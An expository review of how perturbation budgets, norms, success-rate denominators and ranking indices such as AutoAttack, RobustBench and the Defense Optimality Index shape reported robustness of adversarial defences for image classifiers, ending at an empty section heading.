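# How evaluation thresholds and metrics affect the reported robustness of adversarial defences

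## How robustness is measured and where choices enter

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For example, an attacker might change the pixel values in a photograph of a cat by amounts that most people would not notice, so that a classifier that had labelled it correctly now outputs "dog". Researchers have known since about 2013 that neural networks fail in this way, and they have since proposed many defences that train, wrap or filter a model so that altered inputs do less damage. Papers usually summarise a defence by its robust accuracy, which is roughly the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under attack. That figure depends on the model, but also on how much change the evaluator allowed, whether the altered picture still showed a cat, and what the evaluator counted as a successful attack.

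### Threat models and distances

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which is what security researchers call a statement of what the attacker may change, knows and can try. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any wrong answer or a particular one. In malware detection, for example, defenders may only care about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker has the whole model and its parameters, to "black-box", where the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because they can't reasonably count on keeping an algorithm secret. The attacker's capabilities must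 also be limited in some way, because otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct answer.

For images, the limit on a perturbation is nearly always a distance from the original image. A computer stores a colour image as three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. Images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset used in much of this research, are 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The maximum norm of a perturbation, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single number in the list. The Euclidean norm, written $\ell_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the evaluation allows.

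Researchers rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm means eight steps on the original scale. For a pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200, the attacker may move red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208, and may change every other pixel by as much at the same time. Moving all 3,072 numbers in the image by the full eight steps gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74 (8/255 × √3072), more than three times the 0.5 that evaluators conventionally allow in the Euclidean norm on this dataset. But a Euclidean budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move a single number by 127 steps, half the scale, which the maximum-norm budget forbids. Because the two norms allow different attacks, a result under one does not convert into a result under the other.

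### Robust accuracy and the choices inside it

The definition that most image papers share appears in Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*. In symbols:

$$\text{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x_i$ is one of $n$ test inputs, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\delta$ is a perturbation. The subscript $p$ indicates the norm. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, so an input counts towards robust accuracy only if $f$ classifies it correctly under every permitted perturbation. At ε = 0 the formula gives ordinary "clean" accuracy. Robust error is one minus robust accuracy.

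Croce and colleagues note that computing robustness exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, evaluators therefore run an attack, which searches for a perturbation δ that makes the network misclassify the input, and count the inputs for which the attack finds none. Because an attack can miss a δ that exists, the measured robustness is an upper bound on the true robustness.

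The formula involves three choices, and the most visible is the distance together with its threshold. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 reported results for only one threshold. They also knew of no stated reasons for the customary thresholds. Some papers instead plot robust accuracy against the threshold ε, which gives a robustness curve.

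The formula also assumes that altering an input doesn't change its correct label, because it compares the model's answer with $y_i$, the correct label of the *unaltered* input. Croce and colleagues use perturbation budgets from earlier work, which were chosen so that the label should stay the same. If the correct label does change, the altered input is an invalid adversarial example, and the formula counts a classifier's correct new answer as an error. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) give three definitions of an adversarial example, in which the model's answer differs from its answer to the original input, from the true label of the altered input, or from the true label of the original input. These definitions nearly coincide for an accurate classifier and small perturbations, but may differ when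 perturbations are larger.

Evaluators must also decide what counts as a successful attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a wrong label chosen in advance. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, observe that researchers tend to pick whichever makes their claim stronger, using targeted attacks when they propose an attack and untargeted ones when they propose a defence. Evaluators also have to decide how to count repeated attempts on the same input. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions about text and images, reports success both per input, where one working variant is enough, and per variant. If an evaluator makes five variants of each of ten inputs, and exactly one variant works for six of the inputs and none for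 the other four, the attack succeeds on 60% of inputs and with 12% of variants.

### What to divide by

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, or alongside it, but they calculate that rate with different denominators. In an example with two defences and 100 test inputs, we can assume that every input a defence classifies correctly under attack was also classified correctly by that defence before the attack.

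| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean inputs | 90 | 70 |
| Right under attack | 45 | 42 |
| Robust accuracy | 45% | 42% |
| Attack success on inputs first classified correctly | 45 of 90 = 50% | 28 of 70 = 40% |
| Attack success on all inputs | 55 of 100 = 55% | 58 of 100 = 58% |

A has the higher robust accuracy. But the attack succeeds more often on A among inputs the model originally classified correctly, so a paper that reports only this success rate will rank B ahead. Current papers differ in which inputs they count when calculating the rate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count only inputs the model originally got right, as does *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026). Under this convention, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and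 colleagues (2025) divide by the whole test set and count inputs the model already got wrong as successful attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, also divide by the whole set, but add a test on the inputs that every system under comparison gets right. For A and B, that subset would contain between 60 and 70 inputs.

The attack success rate over initially correct inputs isolates the damage that the attack adds, but it can make a poor classifier look robust. A classifier that outputs "cat" for every CIFAR-10 image is right 10% of the time with or without an attack, so its attack success rate is zero. B benefits from a milder version of this effect because it misclassified 30 inputs before the attack. Robust accuracy does not have this problem, which makes it the safer single number for someone choosing a model.

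The gap between conventions is smaller for strong models but does not vanish. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The attack success rate is therefore 19.6% of the images the model classified correctly before the attack, or 24.7% of all images if its initial errors count as successes. The assumption that an attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one can also fail. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) estimated success rates for ready-made attacked images by using a similar clean dataset in place of the missing originals. In a check on 36 models and 19 attacks, the estimate was 3.09 percentage points below the actual rate on average, because some misclassified images were classified correctly once perturbed.

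### The main kinds of defence

In adversarial training, the developer perturbs training inputs to fool the current model, trains on the results with their original labels, and repeats. The developer has to choose a norm and a perturbation budget before training starts, so the choice affects the defence itself as well as its score. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, called adversarial training one of the few approaches that nobody had yet defeated. It lowers clean accuracy, and Bunzel puts the average loss on CIFAR-10 at 7.59 points compared with undefended models of the same or a closely related architecture.

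Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans the input first, often with a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to remove noise from images. As Lee and Kim (2023) describe in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, the purifier adds random noise to the image over a number of steps, enough to mask the attacker's perturbation, and then removes the noise. An ordinary classifier labels the result. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much erases the object to be classified. Because the noise is random, two purification runs on one image can produce different labels, so the evaluator has to decide how many runs to make and how to combine the results.

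A detector flags altered inputs and rejects them. It can miss an attack or reject an unaltered input, and adjusting its threshold to reduce one error tends to increase the other, so Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the trade-off across all thresholds. A larger perturbation budget makes attacks harder to classify correctly but can make them easier to detect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a standard attack at 8/255 alters images so heavily that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them.

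Certified defences replace the search for attacks with a proof. In randomised smoothing, the best-known kind, the system classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation within a certain distance, the certified radius, can change the answer. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and certification gives a lower bound, which Croce and colleagues warn is often far too low. The guarantee also covers only the inputs that the evaluator certified.

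Safeguards for language models include training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Little of the formula applies to them, because an attacker can write any prompt, so there may be no original input to measure a distance from, and a request has no single correct answer. A judge, human or automated, must decide whether a response counts as a successful attack. *Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial research with language models, argues that these problems are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate than the older ones about small image perturbations. False alarms matter as much as they do for image detectors. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) criticises most published tests for omitting them, and points out that a defence which stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate behaviour is impractical.

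### AutoAttack, RobustBench and adaptive attacks

Projected gradient descent is the standard attack in image evaluation. It computes which small change to the pixels would most increase the model's error, takes a step in that direction, moves the result back inside the perturbation budget if it falls outside, and repeats. With a badly chosen step size it can stall, which makes the model look robust. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to choose such settings. It runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and one that uses only the model's outputs. Each attack runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break, so an input counts as broken if any attack succeeds. If two attacks each break 30 of 100 inputs with no overlap, robust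 accuracy is 40%, but a paper that reports only its best single attack would give 70%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Measured robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that grew out of this work, ranks models at fixed reference budgets, which are the conventional values of ε. These are 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the maximum norm on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. The leaderboard excludes models that have random components, have zero gradients, or run an optimisation loop for each input, because these features often hamper standard attacks without adding much robustness. The rule against randomness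 excludes diffusion purifiers, so people who test them have to choose an attack and a scoring rule themselves.

No fixed set of attacks suits every defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after a defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model. By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an attempt at one. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen such defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each must be tuned to its defence. The maintainers of RobustBench treat AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and want the best known robustness figure for each model.

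### Weak attacks and favourable measures

A published robustness figure can be too high because the attack was too weak to find perturbations that would fool the model. Lee and Kim showed this with DiffPure, which purifies inputs with a diffusion model. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 74.38% when the attack got its gradients through a numerical solver. The figure fell to 46.84% when Lee and Kim replaced the solver with a shortened copy of the purification process that they could differentiate directly. AutoAttack with the same improved gradients gave 63.60%. All three figures use the same definition of robust accuracy. The choice of software can also weaken an attack. Cinà and colleagues rated one component of AutoAttack at 90.9% of the best known attack performance on CIFAR-10 in one library and at 26% in another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial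 Frontiers* that readers cannot tell from robust accuracy alone whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak.

However good the attack, a defence can also look better than it is because the chosen measure favours it. Risse and colleagues used the same kind of attack to compare adversarial training with a method that trains on a worst-case bound. Adversarial training had the lower robust error at a perturbation size of 1/255 (38% against 43%) but the higher at 4/255 (68% against 57%), so the developer of either method could claim the lead by publishing only the favourable result. Defence B's 40% in the table above is also correctly calculated, but it was chosen over several figures that support a different conclusion.

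A weak attack and a faulty measure need different remedies. A weak attack can only push robust accuracy up, and more or better search brings it down towards the true value. A measure can err in either direction (counting invalid adversarial examples makes a defence look worse than it is), and choosing the right one takes an argument about what the defence is for, not more computation. In principle, the two faults are easy to separate by changing either the attack or the measure while keeping the other fixed. But attacks optimise for a particular measure, so perturbations found under one may be poor under another. An evaluator who changes the measure therefore has to rerun the attack against the new one, because rescoring old perturbations can leave the evaluation with a weak attack that goes unnoticed.

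## Distance thresholds and the ranking of image classifiers

The classifier that is most accurate under small adversarial perturbations can be the least accurate under larger ones. The ranking of classifiers can therefore change with the perturbation budget, and readers can't check whether it does if a table reports robust accuracy at only one budget.

### Robustness curves

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, called the choice of ε and the choice of norm "somewhat arbitrary" and proposed treating robustness as a function of ε instead. For a classifier $f$ and a distance $d$, their robustness curve is

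$$R(\varepsilon)=P\big[\,\text{there is an }x'\text{ with }d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\text{ and }f(x')\neq y\,\big]$$

where $x$ is a random input and $y$ its correct label. This is the robust error at every budget. Many papers plot robust accuracy instead, written $\rho(\varepsilon)$ below. That curve starts at clean accuracy and can only fall or stay level as ε grows, because a larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does.

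An evaluator could trace the curve by rerunning an ordinary attack at each budget, but a minimum-norm attack is quicker. It searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. A typical one gives each image its own search radius, shrinks the radius after a success, widens it after a failure, and keeps the smallest perturbation that worked. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues get the same information from fixed-budget attacks by running a binary search over ε. Either way, each test image gets one distance (zero if the classifier got the clean image wrong), and robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. For example, if five images have distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 30, in units of 1/255, robust accuracy is 80% at 1/255, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255.

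The estimated curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, like any robust accuracy measured by attack. If an attack works badly on one of two defences, that defence's estimated curve will be too high, which can create a false crossing or hide a real one.

### Rankings that change with the threshold

Risse and colleagues drew such curves for five small CIFAR-10 networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently. Three used standard training, adversarial training and training on a worst-case bound, respectively. The other two used a "margin" method, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. One version combines this method with adversarial training, and the other enlarges margins in two norms at once. The table gives robust error in the maximum norm, so lower is better.

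| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Worst-case bound | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Margin plus adversarial | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Margin in two norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training is the best of the five methods at 1/255, third at 4/255 and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. All three budgets fall within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use. The figures come from a single attack, projected gradient descent with a software library's default settings, and a stronger attack could easily erase the smaller gaps, such as the one between 0.91 and 0.92. The reversal between adversarial training and the worst-case bound is harder to dismiss, because adversarial training leads by 5 points at 1/255 and trails by 19 at 8/255. Standard training is last at every budget, so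 a single threshold was enough to show that the defences had some effect, but not which was most effective.

These networks are weak by current standards (the best of them keeps 27% robust accuracy at 8/255), but crossings also occur between stronger ones. Dong and colleagues compared eight CIFAR-10 models, including standard adversarial training and TRADES, a variant with an explicit trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. TRADES was more accurate than standard adversarial training at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). Both budgets are above the usual 8/255, so this crossing would matter only to someone concerned with quite visible perturbations.

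A toy example from Risse and colleagues shows how the ranking of two classifiers can reverse as the perturbation budget grows. Both classifiers separate the same data perfectly, but one has a smooth boundary and the other a squiggly one. Half of the points lie within ε of the smooth boundary and the rest lie more than 2ε from it, while every point lies between ε and 2ε from the squiggly boundary. The smooth classifier therefore has a robust error of 0.5 at budgets of both ε and 2ε, while the squiggly classifier's error rises from 0 at ε to 1 at 2ε.

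They also prove a general version. For any two finite sets of positive thresholds with no member in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every threshold in one set, and the other classifier does at every threshold in the other set.

The proof needs only points on a line. Both classifiers predict 0 to the left of their boundary and 1 to the right, but one boundary is at $-d$ and the other at $d$. All points with label 0 lie left of $-d$ and all points with label 1 lie right of $d$, so both classifiers are correct on all clean data. If $d$ is large enough, a permitted perturbation can push only left-hand points across the boundary at $-d$ and only right-hand points across the boundary at $d$. Each classifier's robust error then depends on a different group of points, and the two groups can be spaced so that the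 classifier with the higher robust error alternates as the distance threshold increases.

One example uses thresholds 1, 2, 3 and 4, with $d=4$. The left-hand points lie at distances 0.5 and 2.5 from their boundary, with probabilities 1/7 and 2/7, and the right-hand points lie at distances 1.5 and 3.5 from theirs, with probability 2/7 each. At the four thresholds, the left classifier's robust errors are 1/7, 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and the right classifier's are 0, 2/7, 2/7 and 4/7, so the classifier with the lower error changes at every step.

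The theorem means that results at a finite list of thresholds can't determine how two classifiers rank at the thresholds left out. It doesn't mean that real defences behave this way, and the leads in its construction must shrink as the list gets longer. If every lead is at least ten percentage points, the ranking can reverse at most ten times, because each reversal requires one classifier's error curve to rise at least 20 points and neither curve can rise more than 100. A few well-spaced thresholds would therefore catch most differences large enough to matter, but 12 of the 22 conference papers that Risse and colleagues checked used only one. Five others used a few, and five covered the range thoroughly. Three of those last five concerned randomised smoothing, which produces a result for every radius anyway.

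### Training at the threshold used for testing

Crossings are more of a concern when developers know the test threshold in advance. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) gives a clear example using MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The usual budget for MNIST is 0.3 in the maximum norm, on a 0–1 scale. Schott and colleagues compared the leading adversarially trained network of the time, by Madry and colleagues, with their own model, Binary ABS, which rounds each pixel to black or white, trains a separate generative model for each digit, and picks the digit whose model best fits the picture.

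At a threshold of 0.3, the adversarially trained network kept 88% accuracy and Binary ABS kept 77%. But the median distance, the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%, was 0.34 for the adversarially trained network and 0.44 for Binary ABS. The adversarially trained network therefore lost 38 points of accuracy between 0.3 and 0.34. Schott and colleagues point out that this network was optimised for 0.3, and that a threshold of 0.35 would have strongly favoured their own model.

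The figure of 0.44 may be too generous, because the researchers had an interest in that conclusion and because rounding the pixels removes the gradients that many attacks rely on, though they also ran attacks that need no gradients. The steep drop in the other curve does not depend on whether 0.44 is accurate. An ordinary network that rounds its pixels, with no adversarial training, reached the same median of 0.34.

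Risse and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern. They plotted curves for networks trained with the margin method plus adversarial training on four datasets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the slope changed at about 0.1, the training budget. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary until its distance from the data was just above the threshold, which lowers robust error at that threshold but does little else. They describe the change as only a possible sign of overfitting and report no such change for CIFAR-10 or traffic signs.

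In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small Fashion-MNIST networks with projected gradient descent, each at one of two budgets.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

A comparison at 0.1 would make these two networks look almost equal, but at 0.2 the one with the larger training budget keeps nearly all its accuracy while the other loses nearly all of it. The first network is ahead even at 0.1, and it loses only 1.6 points of clean accuracy. That may not carry over to harder datasets, since Durgule used a single compact architecture.

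Training at a perturbation limit of 0.3 is legitimate if attackers can't exceed 0.3, but hardly anyone believes that real attackers keep exactly to the customary limit. Researchers use the score at 0.3 as evidence of robustness to small perturbations in general, and it is poor evidence of that if accuracy collapses at 0.34.

### How far apart the classes are

A sensible threshold also depends on the data. Risse and colleagues measured the inter-class distance, the distance from an example to the nearest example of a different class. The smallest distance in the maximum norm, on a 0–1 scale, was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.36 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. Turning an MNIST image into an image of a different digit from the dataset therefore means changing at least one pixel from nearly black to nearly white or the reverse. For some pairs of different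 traffic signs, no pixel has to change by more than 18 steps out of 255.

Any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness once the attack budget reaches half the smallest distance between images of different classes. If two images with different labels are 0.27 apart, a budget of 0.135 lets an attacker move both of them to the same halfway image. No classifier can give that image both labels, so it must fail on one of the two originals. The limits are therefore about 0.44 for MNIST, 0.18 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.135 for CIFAR-10 (34/255) and 0.035 for traffic signs (9/255). Risse and colleagues instead place the limit at roughly the full distance, or about 0.25 for CIFAR-10.

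*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) applies this condition to four image datasets. Apart from a few very noisy examples, the classes were separated by three to seven times the usual ε, and so by more than 2ε. The distances alone therefore do not rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust at the usual ε on these datasets.

The usual budget of 0.3 for MNIST is below the dataset's limit of 0.44, and 8/255 is far below the limit for CIFAR-10. For the traffic signs, 8/255 would be just within the limit, while 0.3 would be more than four times the smallest inter-class distance. Durgule's larger budget of 0.2 is slightly above the limit for Fashion-MNIST. That rules out a perfect score but perhaps lowers the best possible score very little, since the closest pair of images sets the limit and most pairs are further apart. Risse and colleagues used at most 10,000 images from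 most of these datasets, and the smallest distance in a full dataset can only be the same or smaller.

Inter-class distance can reveal that a threshold is too large, but a threshold below that distance may still be too large. In the maximum norm, no MNIST image comes within 0.88 of an image of a different digit, yet a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image a uniform mid-grey. An adversarial example is invalid once the image no longer fits its original label, which can happen long before it matches an image from another class. Inter-class distance also doesn't predict how robust a trained model will be. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that datasets with larger inter-class distances tend to give higher robust accuracy, but that a smoothed version of MNIST gave lower robust accuracy than other versions with the same inter-class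 distance.

### Ranking defences without choosing a threshold

In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues published *Adversarial Frontiers*, the largest test of these ideas so far. They estimated whole curves for 30 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 (labelled C1 to C20) and 10 for ImageNet (I1 to I10), using 1,000 images per dataset. They did this for four norms: the maximum norm, the Euclidean norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and the number of values changed.

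They first needed a way to tell how good their attacks were. For each image they take the smallest distance that any attack in a large pool finds, and the curve from these distances is the "attack frontier". They then score an attack $a$ on a model $f$ with the Attack Optimality Index:

$$\text{AOI}(a,f)=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A_{*}}$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, $A_a$ is the area under the attack's robust accuracy curve, and $A_*$ is the area under the frontier. The product $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the area that would remain if no attack worked. The index is the area this attack removes divided by the area the whole pool removes.

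Suppose the pool's best distances are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 30, as in the earlier example, and one attack finds 0, 3, 6, 12 and 30. The rectangle has an area of 0.8 × 30 = 24. The area under the frontier is 9.2 and the area under the attack's curve is 10.2, so the index is (24 − 10.2)/(24 − 9.2) = 13.8/14.8, or 93%.

Running the whole pool on every new model would take a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues built combinations of attacks that need less. Using 17 defences, they built each combination by adding computation step by step wherever it raised the average index most, up to a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image (a query is one forward or backward pass through the model). They then tested the combinations on the other 13 defences. With 12,000 queries, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack's index on 12 of the 13 in the Euclidean norm and on 10 in the maximum norm.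 In the maximum norm, AutoAttack at its own reference budgets was still stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average, an error too small to explain large differences between curves.

To rank defences, they reverse the construction. For each image, the "defence frontier" takes the *largest* distance that any defence in the set achieves. The Defense Optimality Index of a model is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this frontier:

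$$d^{*}(x)=\max_{f}\,d(x;f),\qquad \text{DOI}(f)=\frac{A(f)}{A_{\text{def}}^{*}}$$

In these formulas, $d(x;f)$ is the smallest perturbation of image $x$ that the attacks found against model $f$. Both areas are measured up to the budget at which the defence frontier reaches zero, which removes the need to choose a reference ε. The table compares ranks at the reference budget with ranks under the index for some of the defences that changed position.

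| Defence | Dataset and norm | Robust accuracy at reference budget | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | CIFAR-10, maximum | 67.9% (1st of 20) | 83.8% (2nd) |
| C6 | CIFAR-10, maximum | 66.7% (3rd) | 87.7% (1st) |
| C19 | CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 70.3% (5th) | 59.5% (8th) |
| C9 | CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 58.9% (15th) | 60.4% (7th) |
| C8 | CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 62.2% (14th) | 73.9% (3rd) |
| I3 | ImageNet, maximum | 54.1% (1st of 10) | 75.0% (4th) |
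| I9 | ImageNet, maximum | 54.0% (2nd) | 83.9% (1st) |

### How large the rank shifts are

Scionis and colleagues also recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten budgets. In the Euclidean norm on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places over that range. In the maximum norm on ImageNet, all ten defences moved at least two places. Yet they report only one pair of defences, I1 and I3, whose order in the maximum norm reverses beyond the reference budget.

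These results are compatible because the ten budgets lie on both sides of the reference. At budgets near zero, defences rank by clean accuracy, so a defence with high clean accuracy can start near the top and fall behind well before 4/255. Such a reversal changes the ranks but doesn't count as a crossing beyond the reference. The introduction to *Adversarial Frontiers* attributes the reordering to budgets "beyond" the reference, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

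Ranks also exaggerate small differences. At the Euclidean reference budget of 0.5, 11 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences score between 62.2% and 70.4%, so a change of eight points can move a defence ten places. Only four of the 20 were adversarially trained solely for the Euclidean norm, and 12 were trained solely for the maximum norm, so much of this instability involves defences tested outside the setting they were built for.

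The count of one crossing is probably too low, though. I3 leads I9 by one image in 1,000 at 4/255 but trails it by 8.9 points on the index. If their curves did not cross again beyond 4/255, I9 would have to gain its entire advantage at smaller budgets. Its lead would have to average at least 4.8 points from zero to 4/255, yet vanish just before 4/255. (The area under the frontier is at least 54.1% of the stretch up to 4/255, and 8.9% of that is 4.8 points.) A crossing at or just after 4/255 is more likely. The same doubt applies to C6 and C4, and to C17 and C20.

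However, in the best-known leaderboard setting (CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm), the reference budget of 8/255 ranks defences much as the index does. No defence moves more than two places between the two rankings, ignoring three tied at zero. This is probably because the leading defences all use adversarial training in that norm and have curves of similar shape.

### What the index weights

The index depends on which defences are in the pool, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a defence can change the existing models' scores but not their order, because every model's area is divided by the frontier's area. For example, a new defence that raised the frontier's area by 10% would lower C6 from 87.7% to 79.7% and C4 from 83.8% to 76.2%, and C6 would still lead. Scores from different pools, norms or datasets are therefore not comparable. The order does depend on the attacks, all of which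 use gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients could rank higher than it deserves.

The larger problem is that the index replaces one threshold with a weighting of all of them. The area under a robust accuracy curve equals the average size of the smallest successful perturbation, because each image adds to the curve only up to that size. The index therefore ranks defences by this average, and an image that withstands 40/255 counts as much as five images that withstand 8/255 each.

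In the five-image example, the first defence (A) has distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 30, which average 9.2. Suppose defence B has distances of 3, 5, 10, 12 and 12 on the same images, averaging 8.4. B has higher robust accuracy at every budget below 12/255, by at least 20 points. But the defence frontier averages 12, so A scores 77% and B scores 70%. A's higher score comes from a single image that withstands 30/255, a perturbation few people would call small. Some of the perturbations credited at this end of the curve may even have changed the correct label. The average certified radius, a similar summary for certified defences, rewards a few very secure images in the same way.

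Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area under the curve can't show whether a defence is stronger at small or large budgets, and that users should consider which part of the curve matters to them. They also find that the ranking hardly changes between 4,000 and 12,000 queries. This shows that the estimates are stable, but it isn't evidence that every budget should have equal weight.

The ranking also depends on the choice of norm. C6 is first of 20 in the maximum norm and 16th in the Euclidean norm. C8, which was trained with the L1 norm (the sum of absolute changes), is first in that norm and 16th in the maximum norm. Göpfert and colleagues had shown why such differences are possible. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or squeezes the curve, but for a curved decision boundary it can change the curve's shape completely. In one of their examples, every point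 is at a Euclidean distance of 1 from the boundary, so the Euclidean curve jumps from zero to one while the curves in other norms climb gradually.

The choice of threshold or weighting can change the ranking of two defences only if their curves cross. In the maximum norm, C9's curve is below C6's at every budget, so C6 ranks higher under any threshold or weighting.

### The case for a fixed reference budget

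A reference budget that everyone must use prevents authors from choosing a flattering one. Using Risse and colleagues' table, the developer of the two-norm margin method could report that it beats adversarial training at 8/255 (an error of 0.91 against 0.92) and omit 4/255, where it loses (0.74 against 0.68). A curve still leaves authors some of this freedom, because they decide where the axis ends and which part to discuss.

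The reference budget is also meant to be small enough to leave the true label unchanged. Croce and colleagues repeat the criticism that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, tested defences outside the threat models they were trained for and used excessively large perturbations. At least the second criticism also applies to an index that averages over all budgets. A score at a fixed budget also keeps the same meaning over time, whereas a Defense Optimality Index changes whenever a better defence is added to the pool.

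However, an announced budget gives developers a target, and Schott and colleagues' results show that robustness can drop abruptly just past it. Testing each defence in its own training setting is fair to the developers, but it makes such a drop less likely to be found. A more ordinary problem in the ImageNet results is that I3 ranks first at 4/255 by a single image, and readers cannot tell from that score that I9 does much better over the whole curve.

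Most of these arguments concern which number should decide the ranking, and none is a reason to leave out the curve. In 2020, Risse and colleagues attributed the continued use of single thresholds to a lack of awareness of their shortcomings, though they also noted that curves for large models and datasets take a lot of computing. The amount of computing is a weaker objection now. The combination in *Adversarial Frontiers* that needs the fewest queries estimates a complete curve with 4,000 per image, while AutoAttack needed up to 6,691 for a single point in the maximum norm on the 13 defences held back for testing.

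## Image perturbations that change the true label

A perturbation budget should ensure that the altered image still shows what the original showed. A norm can't ensure this, because it measures only how much the pixel values change. In an ImageNet example from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple moves the image a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is barely visible. A budget of 19 permits both changes, so a model robust to every perturbation within it would have to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

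A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a measure always put two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes, someone could classify every new image correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest. Any practical measure, including the learned perceptual distances that some evaluators use, is therefore an approximation.

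### Two opposite errors

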